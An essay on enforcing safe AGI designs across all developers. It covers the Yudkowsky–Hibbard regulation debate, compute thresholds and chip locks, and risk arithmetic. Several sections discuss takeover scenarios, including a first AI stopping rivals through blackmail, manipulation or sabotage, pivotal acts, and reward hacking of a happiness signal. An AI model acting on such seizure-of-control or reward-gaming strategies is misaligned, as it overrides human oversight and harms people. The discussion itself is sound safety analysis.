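# The enforcement problem for friendly AI: would a proven safe design bind the developers who come after?

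## Why a proof of safety does not settle what others build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Most research on making AGI safe concerns the design of a single system. The enforcement problem is how to get every later developer to use a safe design once one exists.

*Imposing FAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asks how anyone would enforce the idea that all AGIs must be Friendly AIs (FAIs), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AGIs designed to stay beneficial to people even as they become more capable. The post supposes that someone has found a method for building one, can show that the method is not a dangerous mistake, and has popularised it before anybody builds an AGI, or at least before an AGI goes "FOOM" (rapidly improves itself).

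"FOOM" is forum slang for a hard takeoff, in which a system improves itself so fast that it passes all others before people can respond. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then spot further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each gain helps produce the next. The deadline in the post comes from the speed of such a takeoff, because regulators can inspect a careless rival over months or take it to court, but can do neither if the rival's system goes from harmless to unbeatable in a week.

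The post's writer thinks AGI cannot be controlled the way nuclear and biological weapons can. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and biological weapons need large laboratories, so an authority can control the weapons by controlling the materials or the laboratories. AGI might need only the right algorithms, the right code and enough computing power.

Computing power is the one physical item on that list, and people can measure it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would together perform about 8.6 × 10^24 in a hundred days. A compute threshold is a limit, set by law or treaty, on the number of operations used to train a model or the number per second that can be performed in one place.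 A hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into the chip itself, would go further by reporting or restricting what the chip does.

So the post may be too quick to dismiss scarcity as a means of control. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, list inputs that an authority could try to ration, including supercomputers, programmers, electricity and chip factories. They judge the factories the rarest, counting about 200 worldwide, each costing billions of dollars. But they also note that the world may already have enough computers to create AGI, and that rationing would require a global authority, which does not exist.

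The number of developers able to build powerful AI can also grow. Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that as computing power increases, people experimenting blindly need less brilliance to wipe out the human species, but building a Friendly AI gets no easier. Open-weight models also lower the barrier, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can then run and alter them without paying for the original training.

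### The missing premise

A verified safe design is a design with a mathematical proof that systems built to it meet a stated safety specification, under stated assumptions. Write D(x) for "system x follows the design" and S(x) for "system x is safe". The proof then gives:

*for every system x, if D(x), then S(x).*

The hope is a different statement:

*for every AGI x that anyone builds, S(x).*

The hope follows from the proof only with a further premise, that every AGI anyone builds satisfies D(x). That premise is a claim about what companies, governments and hobbyists will do, and more work on the theorem cannot establish it. More developers might adopt the design if it were simpler or cheaper, but then its simplicity or price, rather than the proof, would have persuaded them.

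Not every AGI has to follow the safe design if those that don't cannot do much harm, or if something reliably stops them. Much of the disagreement about enforcement is about whether either condition holds.

A defector here is any developer who builds AGI without the safe design. Some will not want to use it. *Imposing FAI* mentions actively malicious people, but a developer could also think the danger is exaggerated, or want a system for purposes that the specification rules out. The post allows for one hopeful case, in which Friendliness makes an AI stronger than any unfriendly rival could be, and this is obvious to everyone. That would persuade ambitious and sceptical developers to use the design, but it would do little to stop someone who wants destruction.

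Other developers will want to use the design but find that doing so takes too much time or money, or sacrifices too much capability. These burdens of building safely are called the "alignment tax". Publishing a design saves others the work of discovering it but does not remove this tax, so a laboratory that is short of money or behind its competitors may decide to put off using it.

Then there are developers who adopt the design and build it wrongly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* has an example in its list of ways to fail. A team might possess a theory under which a system can rewrite itself again and again while provably preserving some fixed property, and yet lack the understanding to choose a property that does what the programmers think it does. The proof would hold, and the system would faithfully preserve the wrong thing. (How much a proof about software covers once the software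 meets hardware and people is a matter for the discussion of machines that run only proved systems.)

The worry about later builders has a little historical support. Turchin and colleagues recall that scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, studied whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. By their account, later programmes took less care: the Soviets exploded a bomb over their own troops, and workers in India dropped explosives meant for the country's first bomb while assembling it. These are two anecdotes about one technology, and followers can also learn from pioneers. Still, the anecdotes are a reason not to assume that whoever copies a safe design will be as careful as whoever proved it safe.

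Unwilling, poor and mistaken developers call for different remedies. Penalties may persuade a developer that refuses to adopt the safe design. They do nothing for one that sincerely believes it has complied, because only an outside check would find the error. A developer that cannot afford the design needs money or a cheaper one, though a strict enough law could also put it out of business.

### How risk adds up over many projects

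Even if most developers use the design, much of the danger may remain. Dewey (2015) argues in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if each AI project carries some existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or comparably permanent ruin, humanity's chances of survival decay exponentially until something ends the period of risk.

If each project has the same probability *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the others, the chance that *n* projects cause none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Each additional project multiplies the chance of avoiding disaster by 1 − *p*, so for any *p* above zero, that chance approaches zero as *n* grows.

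A hypothetical example shows how dangerous it could be if some developers don't use the safe design. Suppose there are 100 independent projects, and each has a 20% chance of causing a global disaster unless it uses the safe design, which reduces its chance to zero.

| Projects using the design | Projects without it | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |
| 50 | 50 | about 1 in 70,000 |
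| 90 | 10 | 11% |
| 95 | 5 | 33% |
| 99 | 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

At 95% adoption, which would be a great success for almost any voluntary standard, the chance that all five holdouts avoid disaster is 0.8^5, or about one in three. At 99%, with one holdout, it is 80%, so nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the last few holdouts. The risk depends on the number of holdouts rather than the adoption rate. If the field grows to 1,000 projects and adoption stays at 95%, there are 50 holdouts, and the chance of no disaster falls from one in three to one in 70,000.

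The calculation should also include mistakes by adopters. If each of the 95 adopters still has a 1% chance of causing a disaster because it built the design wrongly, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^95, or about 38%. Adding the risk from the five defectors lowers the chance of no disaster to about 13%. Under these assumptions, a small error rate among adopters reduces the chance of avoiding disaster almost as much as the defectors do.

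The assumption of independence is doubtful because projects copy each other's methods, so their risks probably rise and fall together. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that every system without the design is disastrous and an 80% chance that none is, so the chance of no disaster is 80% whether one project defects or five do. Real projects would fall somewhere between this case and full independence. People would also have grounds to lower their estimate of *p* after twenty uneventful projects. Neither point shows that high adoption is enough by itself, but both are reasons not to read the table as a forecast.

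Dewey made an earlier version of the argument in a set of slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), which considers the number of times a powerful system is used rather than the number of projects. Over many uses, a catastrophe through accidental misuse becomes likely. By that reasoning, a single developer running a single system can build up the same risk. The slides also say that the safety of later people would depend on how well they understand the risks, how well they can coordinate, and what technical safety knowledge they have. A published safe design adds to the technical knowledge but does little to change coordination.

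In the 2015 paper Dewey asks what could bring the period of risk to an end. A strategy would have to survive government involvement, whether governments nationalise projects, regulate them or restrict them. It would have to allow for the fact that controlling a powerful AI is harder than merely building one. And it would have to cope with many projects being "unable or unwilling" to make the investment that control requires. He finds four classes of strategy that could plausibly work:

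- international coordination;
- a sovereign AI, which Turchin and colleagues gloss as a superintelligent AI that acts independently on a global scale;
- an AI-empowered project, in which people use the capabilities of powerful AI to end the danger;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

Each of the four items on the list puts someone, or something, in a position to affect projects other than its own. The list does not include publishing a solution and leaving each project free to use it.

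### How many developers have to cooperate

In Yudkowsky's view, whether partial adoption of a safe design is enough depends on how much harm one AI can do. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) sorts strategies by the cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy is one that an individual defector or a small group can catastrophically defeat. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and funding in one place to get a specific task done.

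He considers unanimous strategies unworkable. He thinks majoritarian strategies can sometimes work for people who have decades to spend on them, but that local strategies are usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he observes, but vastly easier than bringing about a global political change.

Nobody can simply choose the easiest kind of strategy, though, because the facts about AI determine which kind can work. A majoritarian strategy works if the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky compares this to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when defectors could do harm but not ruin everything. Most researchers would not want to build an unfriendly AI, so they would copy each other's successes. Laws could require them to report their safety strategies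 or punish them for damage, and it would not matter much if the laws missed some people. Under these conditions, a published safe design would solve most of the problem, and 95% adoption would be a very good result.

He also describes a less dangerous scenario, in which one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, could fend off any number of hostile AIs. That might hold if institutions could reliably identify Friendly AIs, give them power, and take that power back.

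In the bad case, one AI can destroy humanity despite everything that Friendly AIs do to protect it, and no AI can stop people from building one AI after another. Only a unanimous strategy would then work. Yudkowsky compares this case to dealing cards from a deck, where you will eventually deal the ace of clubs if you keep going. The table above describes the same case, since it treats every defector as a new chance of disaster that nobody can prevent. Yudkowsky thinks this balance of abilities is unlikely, though he offers little argument for that. He expects that the first AGI past some threshold will be able to decide what happens to all later ones. This first-mover advantage would make a local strategy possible, but very hard.

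The card deck analogy also counts against safe designs in which AIs choose not to increase their capabilities past a fixed point. Designers might build such AIs, perhaps because a limited system is easier to prove things about. Yudkowsky argues that these capped AIs "cancel out of the equation" if they can neither defeat uncapped ones nor prevent people from making them. Even if the capped AIs were perfectly safe, people would go on building uncapped ones.

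Yudkowsky concludes that a majoritarian strategy works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. This is the most important condition for enforcement, and the claim is close to true by definition. He also claims that whether a single defector can do this is a natural feature of the space of AI designs, no more subject to human decision than the speed of light. That is more open to dispute, because the damage an AI can do surely depends on the world it acts in as well as on its design. In his own example of a fast route to power, an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and people can decide to screen such orders. He replies in the chapter that if one path is blocked, a capable enough system will choose another. This reply is strong for an AI far beyond human ability, but much weaker for one only somewhat better than its opponents, which has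 to find the other path before someone notices its first attempt. Whether a single defector could cause a catastrophe therefore depends on how large a lead one system could get, and in 2008 Yudkowsky called his view of sharp jumps an opinion and not a calculation.

### Local and global solutions

Turchin and colleagues divide the field differently, by which machines a solution affects. A local solution affects only one AI, while a global solution affects any potential AI in the world. They count AI ethics, alignment (giving a system the intended goals) and "boxing" (confining it) as local. In an earlier version of the paper, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger list among their main points that alignment is a local solution, not a global one. A verified safe design is also local, however good the proof, because it governs only the systems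 that people build to it.

Yudkowsky uses "local" to describe how many people must act, while Turchin and colleagues use it to describe how many machines are affected. If one laboratory built a Friendly AI that then restrained every rival, its strategy would be local in Yudkowsky's sense, but the solution would be global in theirs. A ban on AGI that every country obeyed would also be global in its effect, but it would not be local in Yudkowsky's sense because every country would have to cooperate.

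They say a local solution needs some external mechanism to spread it to the rest of the world, and they name two. An international agreement could impose it, or the first AI built on it could become a "singleton", the only global power. Their global solutions fall into four groups. In the first, people ban AGI or otherwise prevent it. In the second, one AI prevents the creation of others. In the third, many AIs hold each other in balance and police any rogue. In the fourth, people merge with AI or become part of it.

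The scenario in *Imposing FAI* has a minor place in their survey. The survey lists spreading safety theory to every AI creator, and selling safety tools as a service, among indirect measures that make it more likely that the first AI will have human-compatible goals. The situation they would most like to avoid is one in which one organisation understands the safety solutions well and another creates the AI. To avoid it, they suggest gathering the best researchers into a single project that does both jobs and creates the AI first. Other groups would still be free to build what they like unless the project's AI intervened.

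## The 2003 dispute over regulating AI design

A government could try to require developers by law to use a safe design. In May 2003 Yudkowsky argued about this on a public mailing list with Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hibbard thought AI would almost certainly be unsafe unless democratic governments regulated it, while Yudkowsky thought governments would choose the wrong rules. Their argument led to a draft regulation that included numbers, which is unusual for such arguments.

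### Why Yudkowsky opposed a law

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) describes a design for a benevolent AI and explains why he doesn't want Congress to make it law. He expects the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who are also the most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI (section 4.2.1 in the version Hibbard read). A committee, he argues, would enforce whatever looked most plausible to it, which in his experience means some "unbreakable" rule like the robot laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He concedes that a review board could help if at least one leading project were less competent than the board, but says the board would also impose its ideas on all the better projects.

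Yudkowsky then argued that nobody could check compliance. Safety guidelines for nanotechnology recommend that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles it. An inspector can verify this fairly easily and, with more effort, could also verify that an AI has certain structural features. But Yudkowsky's design also depended on the programmers not fooling themselves about their motives when they explained them to the AI, and he saw no way to inspect for that. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts. You can force someone who doesn't understand the idea to write code that looks modular, but it probably won't be. He did not believe any law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court objectively verify compliance. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge how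 well a project was doing.

The argument about the brightest researchers is the weaker of the two, and Yudkowsky undercuts it himself a few pages earlier. He already believed, as he repeated in 2004, that more computing power makes an AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly. With a great excess of computing power, a project that skipped Friendliness would finish ahead of the others, and he thought humanity might then survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

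A verified safe design would answer part of the argument about courts. Experts can check a proof even if they can't check a programmer's motives, so a law could require a safety proof for every AGI. Legislators would still have to choose the specification that each design must be proved to meet, and they could choose a bad one.

### Who would choose the values

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that wealthy organisations and governments, rather than researchers, would decide what the most powerful AIs valued. Individuals might have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would buy them, hire the people who had them, or read them in the public domain. Governments might seize them, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than the five-thousand-dollar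 ones on researchers' desks, and their owners would have them pursue profit, if the owners were corporations, or political and military power, if they were governments. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments restrain companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting.

If governments want AIs that serve their own power, they are a questionable choice to oversee AI values. Hibbard relied on a strong public movement to keep them from abusing that role.

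Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the problem is people doing it by accident. In his view, a company that tried to build a profit-seeking AI would lose control of it and perish along with everyone else, rather than get rich at their expense. He listed six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics and rejected all of them. Hibbard replied to them one at a time on 11 May 2003.

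| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence involves understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on computing and on algorithms, and powerful organisations will get the essential algorithms. |
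| There is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, because everyone's technology improves at about the same rate. | He asked where this had come from, and pointed to his book's discussion of how AIs should be trained and how they might evolve. |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He never said that building safe AI is easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | Government workers already regulate nuclear energy designs. Regulating AI won't be simple, but without it AIs will be unsafe. |
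| Officials can understand the design choices that matter, and the public's conflict of interest with developers over them outweighs the developers' greater competence. | Some organisations will want AIs that maximise profit or win wars, and other people will pay for it. |

The fifth assumption matters most for enforcement, and the nuclear comparison gives it little support. Reactor inspectors work from physics that everyone in the field accepts, but in 2003 nobody had an accepted theory of how an AI's design determines its values. Hibbard gave a better answer on 26 May 2003, when he wrote that designers should have to satisfy the regulators. An inspector could then refuse a design he couldn't follow. This would stop designs that nobody can explain, but it could still let through a flawed design whose designer sincerely believed in it and explained it persuasively, and sincere error was what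 Yudkowsky feared most.

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that someone opposed to Friendly AI could be forced to create it: "No way. Not a chance." He said he would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method even with their wholehearted cooperation. He also said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written the same guidelines.

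He allowed that, in theory, he could imagine an exception, with rules so simple and obvious that someone who didn't really understand intelligence could follow them and be safe. A published, proven design with good instructions would come close to that, so some of his pessimism in 2003 was about the lack of such a design.

Yudkowsky's argument is about forcing a developer to build a Friendly AI, which is different from preventing that developer from building an AGI at all. On prevention, he and Hibbard disagreed less than they seemed to. Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people could use them to build an AI without understanding it. That is a decent argument for restricting large computers, and an inspector could enforce such a restriction without knowing anything about Friendliness.

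### The regulation Hibbard drafted

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said no previous advocate of AI regulation had met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard replied on 29 May and began by admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement.

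Hibbard's rule applied to any artifact that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. He defined learning as a change over time in how a system responds to its inputs. Such a machine had to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, the quantity it learns to increase. A separate algorithm, trained on examples by experts in human behaviour, would measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language.

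He guessed that N might be 10^15, based on the opinions of experts. He wanted a number high enough to allow ordinary computing and low enough to exclude machines significantly more intelligent than people. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more could apply for exemptions, and inspections would verify how they used the programs. Courts would settle disputes.

In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, unless they were exempt. Hibbard modeled the project on the Manhattan Project, with contractors and several competing designs. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review of every design, and the project's huge resources would tempt talented people away from illegal work. In the looser version, the government would also license outside projects. Inspectors would sit on their design teams, and the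 designers would have to convince them that the design complied.

To catch illegal projects, Hibbard wanted the authorities to watch for large computing resources and expert designers. He noted that chips are everywhere but are made in relatively few factories. The industry was already discussing a scheme called TCPA, which would use this concentration to put copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed TCPA but proposed borrowing the idea. Every chip above a certain speed would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one tightly connected problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate.

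He set that speed at N/M, where M was 1,000 or 10,000. If N is 10^15, the lock would go into chips faster than 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second. Anyone trying to reach N with weaker, unlocked chips would need more than M of them, which is hard to hide. Another option was to ban open sales of the faster chips and supply them only to certified, inspected server centres. To catch expert designers, he relied on police informers, because an ambitious project needs many people, and some of them take bribes or fall out with their colleagues.

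Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit. International bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, would coordinate regulation and inspection.

Hibbard listed three "wild cards" that could wreck the plan:

- A new technology, such as quantum computing, lets anyone with $100 million make devices capable of 10^30 operations per second.
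- An AI project (he picked one called Novamente) reaches human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second.
- Saddam Hussein uses four truckloads of $100 bills to buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles, hires brilliant AI designers, and builds an unsafe AI in a remote province of Kazakhstan.

The last one exposes a real loophole, though it sounds like a joke. A PlayStation 2 performed a few billion operations per second, far too few to need a lock under either value of M. A million of them would together exceed N, at least in theory, and every chip would still work.

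Hibbard had also considered developers who refuse to cooperate. In the message of 26 May he argued that having to hide their computers, staff and network connections would slow them down, while a government project could have a budget on the scale of national defence. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem", but answered that non-democracies were gradually disappearing and that the richer democracies might get to a safe AI first. These were hopes about world politics, and nothing in the draft would have brought them about.

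### Testing the draft on today's chips

The H100 is a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres. Nvidia lists the SXM version at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI work. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some calculations. The ordinary, or dense, speed is half that, according to a footnote in a datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024), which makes it about 990 trillion, or 0.99 × 10^15, operations per second. A single chip now comes within about 1% of Hibbard's limit for a dangerous machine.

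The comparison depends on what counts as an operation, which Hibbard did not specify. Scientists usually rate supercomputers on 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but slower. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so even on this more generous reading, reaching N would take only 15 chips, or two of the eight-chip servers that the company's partners sell. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in facilities like Japan's Earth Simulator, and he linked to a photograph of that supercomputer with its speed, 4 × 10^13 operations per second, which is less than the speed of one H100.

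The limits on single chips have fared worse. Hibbard thought 10^12 operations per second would be plenty for the pictures and sound that people need close at hand, and he noted predictions that chips would stop improving at about that speed. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, the part of Apple's A17 Pro phone chip that runs AI software performs up to 35 trillion operations per second. These are probably low-precision operations, but the figure is 35 times his higher limit, and the strictest version of his plan would bar shops from selling the phone.

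Regulators could raise N, but they would need a reason for the new number. Hibbard chose 10^15 because he thought it would rule out machines much smarter than people. If he was right, the world passed the dangerous level long ago and the rule would now have to cover an enormous number of machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world was running the equivalent of 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so inspectors who visited only those companies would miss at least three quarters of the total. If Hibbard was wrong, regulators would need some other way to find the dangerous level, and that level would fall whenever someone invented a more efficient algorithm.

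A developer can also get around a limit on computing speed by training for longer. Running at half the permitted speed, it can do the same training in twice the time, which is a good reason to count total operations instead, as some later laws do.

The enforcement scheme around the number has held up much better. Hibbard proposed a compute threshold, a lock built into chips, licensed projects with inspectors inside them, and an international inspectorate, and people still propose versions of all four. Most thinking about hardware controls is still based on his observation that chip factories are scarcer than chips. But his version of the lock depended on a gap of at least a thousandfold between the chips ordinary people use and the machines governments should worry about. Once that gap closed, the rule would have applied to both.

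### A mandate for the wrong design

Yudkowsky's immediate objection was to the value the draft would make compulsory. Hibbard's message of 30 May 2003 quotes him saying that an AI rewarded for happy faces, voices and body language could satisfy its goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work until it had the power to replace people, so tests on weaker versions would not reveal the fault. Yudkowsky added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture as "invariably fatal".

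Hibbard thought this underestimated intelligence. He argued that a baby starts by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and that its love for its mother grows out of those simple values as its mind develops. Similarly, an intelligent machine would come to connect human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of assuming that an AI could be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

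Yudkowsky's reply of 6 June 2006 is the more convincing argument. An AI could know what its programmers had meant and still pursue what they had rewarded. The AI is the code itself, not a reader who is handed the code and asked to return it if there is a mistake. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, likewise told Hibbard that the ability to learn human values does not give a machine the motive to serve them.

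Later that year, Hibbard himself found a fatal flaw in his idea. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that an AI built on it would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but considered it moot.

Nine years after Hibbard proposed that the law require this value in every powerful learning machine, he no longer thought it was safe. Yudkowsky also rejected his earlier work. In the 2006 message, he wrote that he no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and called that work a legitimate example of what not to do. If Congress had asked either man for a design in 2003, it would have got one that he later abandoned. Hibbard's draft also required happiness to be a machine's *only* initial value, so a team that spotted the mistake early would have needed an exemption to avoid it.

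Hibbard could fairly reply that he called the draft an "initial crack", that experts would have revised it, and that legislatures can amend laws. That reply holds if someone finds the error in time to fix it. A proof would not have revealed Hibbard's mistake, because the mistake was in the goal he gave the machine.

### Takeoff speed and the question of 2006

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Hibbard quotes in the message of 26 May, thought SIAI's arguments mostly suited a hard takeoff, while Hibbard's suited a soft one. In a soft takeoff, true AI arrives gradually, leaving time for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

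Hibbard largely accepted this. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and thought it would take years or decades more for their intelligence to rise sharply to very high levels. During that time, he expected machines to start surprising people, voters to become alarmed, and politicians to act. He conceded that if events moved too fast for the public and the government to respond, regulation would come too late.

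Takeoff speed explains a lot of the disagreement, especially over whether a government could correct a bad mandate. It explains less of the disagreement over the limit on computing power. Inspectors would enforce that limit before anyone switched on a forbidden machine, so it could in principle work even if the machine would have taken off within hours. The difficulty is political, because Hibbard himself expected no serious drive for regulation until machines showed real intelligence. In a hard takeoff, that might leave no more than a week to pass a law.

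Yudkowsky doubted Congress as well as the timing, writing in a message of 29 May 2003 that it "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard replied that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or SIAI.

But distrust of Congress leaves open how to deal with other developers. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered a case in which SIAI's system decides against creating superintelligent minds, and asked what would stop others from creating them by other methods. In May 2006 he submitted a question for Yudkowsky to the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He asked whether SIAI intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, "how will your design be enforced other than through government action?"

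Hibbard thought SIAI was very unlikely to develop advanced AI before competitors such as Google, IBM and the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He said this had already happened to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

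## The first safe system as the enforcer

The oldest alternative to a law, which Hibbard's 2006 question pointed to, is to let the first Friendly AI do the enforcing. If one system gets far enough ahead, it can keep anyone from building an unsafe rival. Its designers then have to get the design right only once, and nobody has to persuade a thousand later developers. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a practical reason for taking this route. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI offered such large benefits and such an edge over competitors. The Singularity Institute therefore put its effort into Friendly AI.

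### From a threshold to control

The first-mover advantage that Yudkowsky (2008) expects depends on two assumptions about the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence: if it is unfriendly, it can wipe out humanity, and if it is Friendly, it can keep hostile AIs from coming into existence or doing harm.

The assumption about protection is harder to believe than the one about destruction. Yudkowsky observes, in the same chapter's discussion of nanotechnology, that a weapon usually takes less sophistication than a defence against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. An AI that could ruin the world might likewise be unable to protect it. His best reply is that a Friendly AI would not need a shield if it could stop the attacker's project early, through spying or sabotage.

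He describes three thresholds that would produce a first-mover advantage:

- **Self-improvement.** Past a critical point, an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks or less, and AI projects are so few that no other reaches that point in time.
- **Fast manufacturing.** One AI solves protein folding three days before another, gets nanotechnology six hours before it, and disables the other's research.
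- **A unique resource.** The first AI to absorb the internet keeps other AIs from controlling it, then holds back their projects through economic dominance, blackmail or manipulation.

Yudkowsky guesses that a fast AI might need about a week to get from protein folding to working nanotechnology. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would have some 19,000 years of thinking time in that week. He presents the scenario as speculation, and one part of it has since been loosely tested. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures, and no nanotechnology followed. This hardly refutes him, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool that makes no plans. But DeepMind then released the program, which gave any laboratory a capability he had imagined as one AI's head start.

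Others think the threshold could be lower. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs no smarter than people could overpower civilisation if there were enough of them. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) explains that their numbers could grow suddenly if the software for general intelligence arrives late, because the world will already have a huge stock of cheap computers on which to run copies. This situation, known as a computing overhang, would help the leader, but the next developer could use the same computers.

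Yudkowsky's favourite example of a first mover is the human species, which ended up with all the technology because it got there slightly before its cousins. The example makes the theory look stronger than it is, because even a slight lead in evolution is a very long time, and chimpanzees could not learn from human work the way rival AI developers can read each other's papers and hire each other's engineers.

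A commenter under *Imposing FAI* called the first-mover story an awfully detailed prediction to make without a technical theory of AGI. Yudkowsky's answer to that kind of doubt was that a plan made for slow-growing AIs fails catastrophically if one AI jumps ahead, whereas people who prepared for a jump that never comes can still switch to making most AIs Friendly. This is a good argument for doing the technical work early, but a much weaker one for announcing that your AI will stop everyone else's, because such an announcement can do damage even if the jump never comes.

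### How much the winner would have to control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world government or a superintelligent AI. People who want the first safe system to act as the enforcer disagree about how much it should decide and for how long.

In 2012, Goertzel proposed a temporary arrangement he called an AI Nanny. Turchin and Denkenberger quote him as wanting a "powerful yet limited" AGI that would keep things under control while people worked out how to create something better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with explicit goals, a connection to worldwide surveillance and command of a massive force of robots.

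The surveillance and the robots would do most of the enforcing. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a version with hardly any intelligence, a distributed surveillance system that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. This is close to an ordinary police force with very good computers and worldwide jurisdiction.

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost every safety problem of self-improving AI. If someone has already published a verified safe design, much of that objection no longer applies. Turchin and Denkenberger's objection still does: Goertzel's proposal leaves open how the Nanny would get its power. They think it might require a world government, or a peaceful union of most countries that then brings in the "rogue states" by force. But a government strong enough to install the Nanny could already do much of what the Nanny is meant to do.

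A "pivotal act" is less ambitious than having an AI rule. A limited AI carries out one large task that stops other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. The usual example is burning all the GPUs, the graphics chips on which developers train AI. In the discussion of his 2025 post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai, who has argued against the Singularity Institute's plans since 2004, points out that everyone would start building new GPUs the next day and the race would resume. He adds that Yudkowsky never really had this task in mind, but he suspects the real one has similar problems.

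Replacing the world's chips would take years, so burning them would delay other developers. To extend the delay, the AI would have to burn the new chips too, or leave behind an institution that kept people from making them. Either way, enforcement would be permanent rather than a single act, and someone would have to be in charge of it.

### Who would accept it

Turchin and Denkenberger note that if a US company built the first safe system and it had to prevent another from appearing in China, this would be an act of war under international law. A government that saw such a system coming might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They compare the system to Herman Kahn's doomsday machine, a bomb able to kill all of humanity. Building one could be more provocative than launching a nuclear attack, and even the intention might interest the secret services. They also warn that if following a safety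 theory means taking over the world, it may not be possible to share the theory openly, because the resulting AI would be an illegal cyberweapon. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to publish a safe design and have the first system built on it police the others.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that planning a pivotal act makes rivals race and distrust each other. A laboratory that expects a competitor to disable its computers has strong reason to build powerful AI first, hide its progress and keep inspectors out. This is true even if the competitor is sincere and its AI would be perfectly safe. The harm also starts as soon as others learn of the plan, while any benefit comes only once the plan succeeds.

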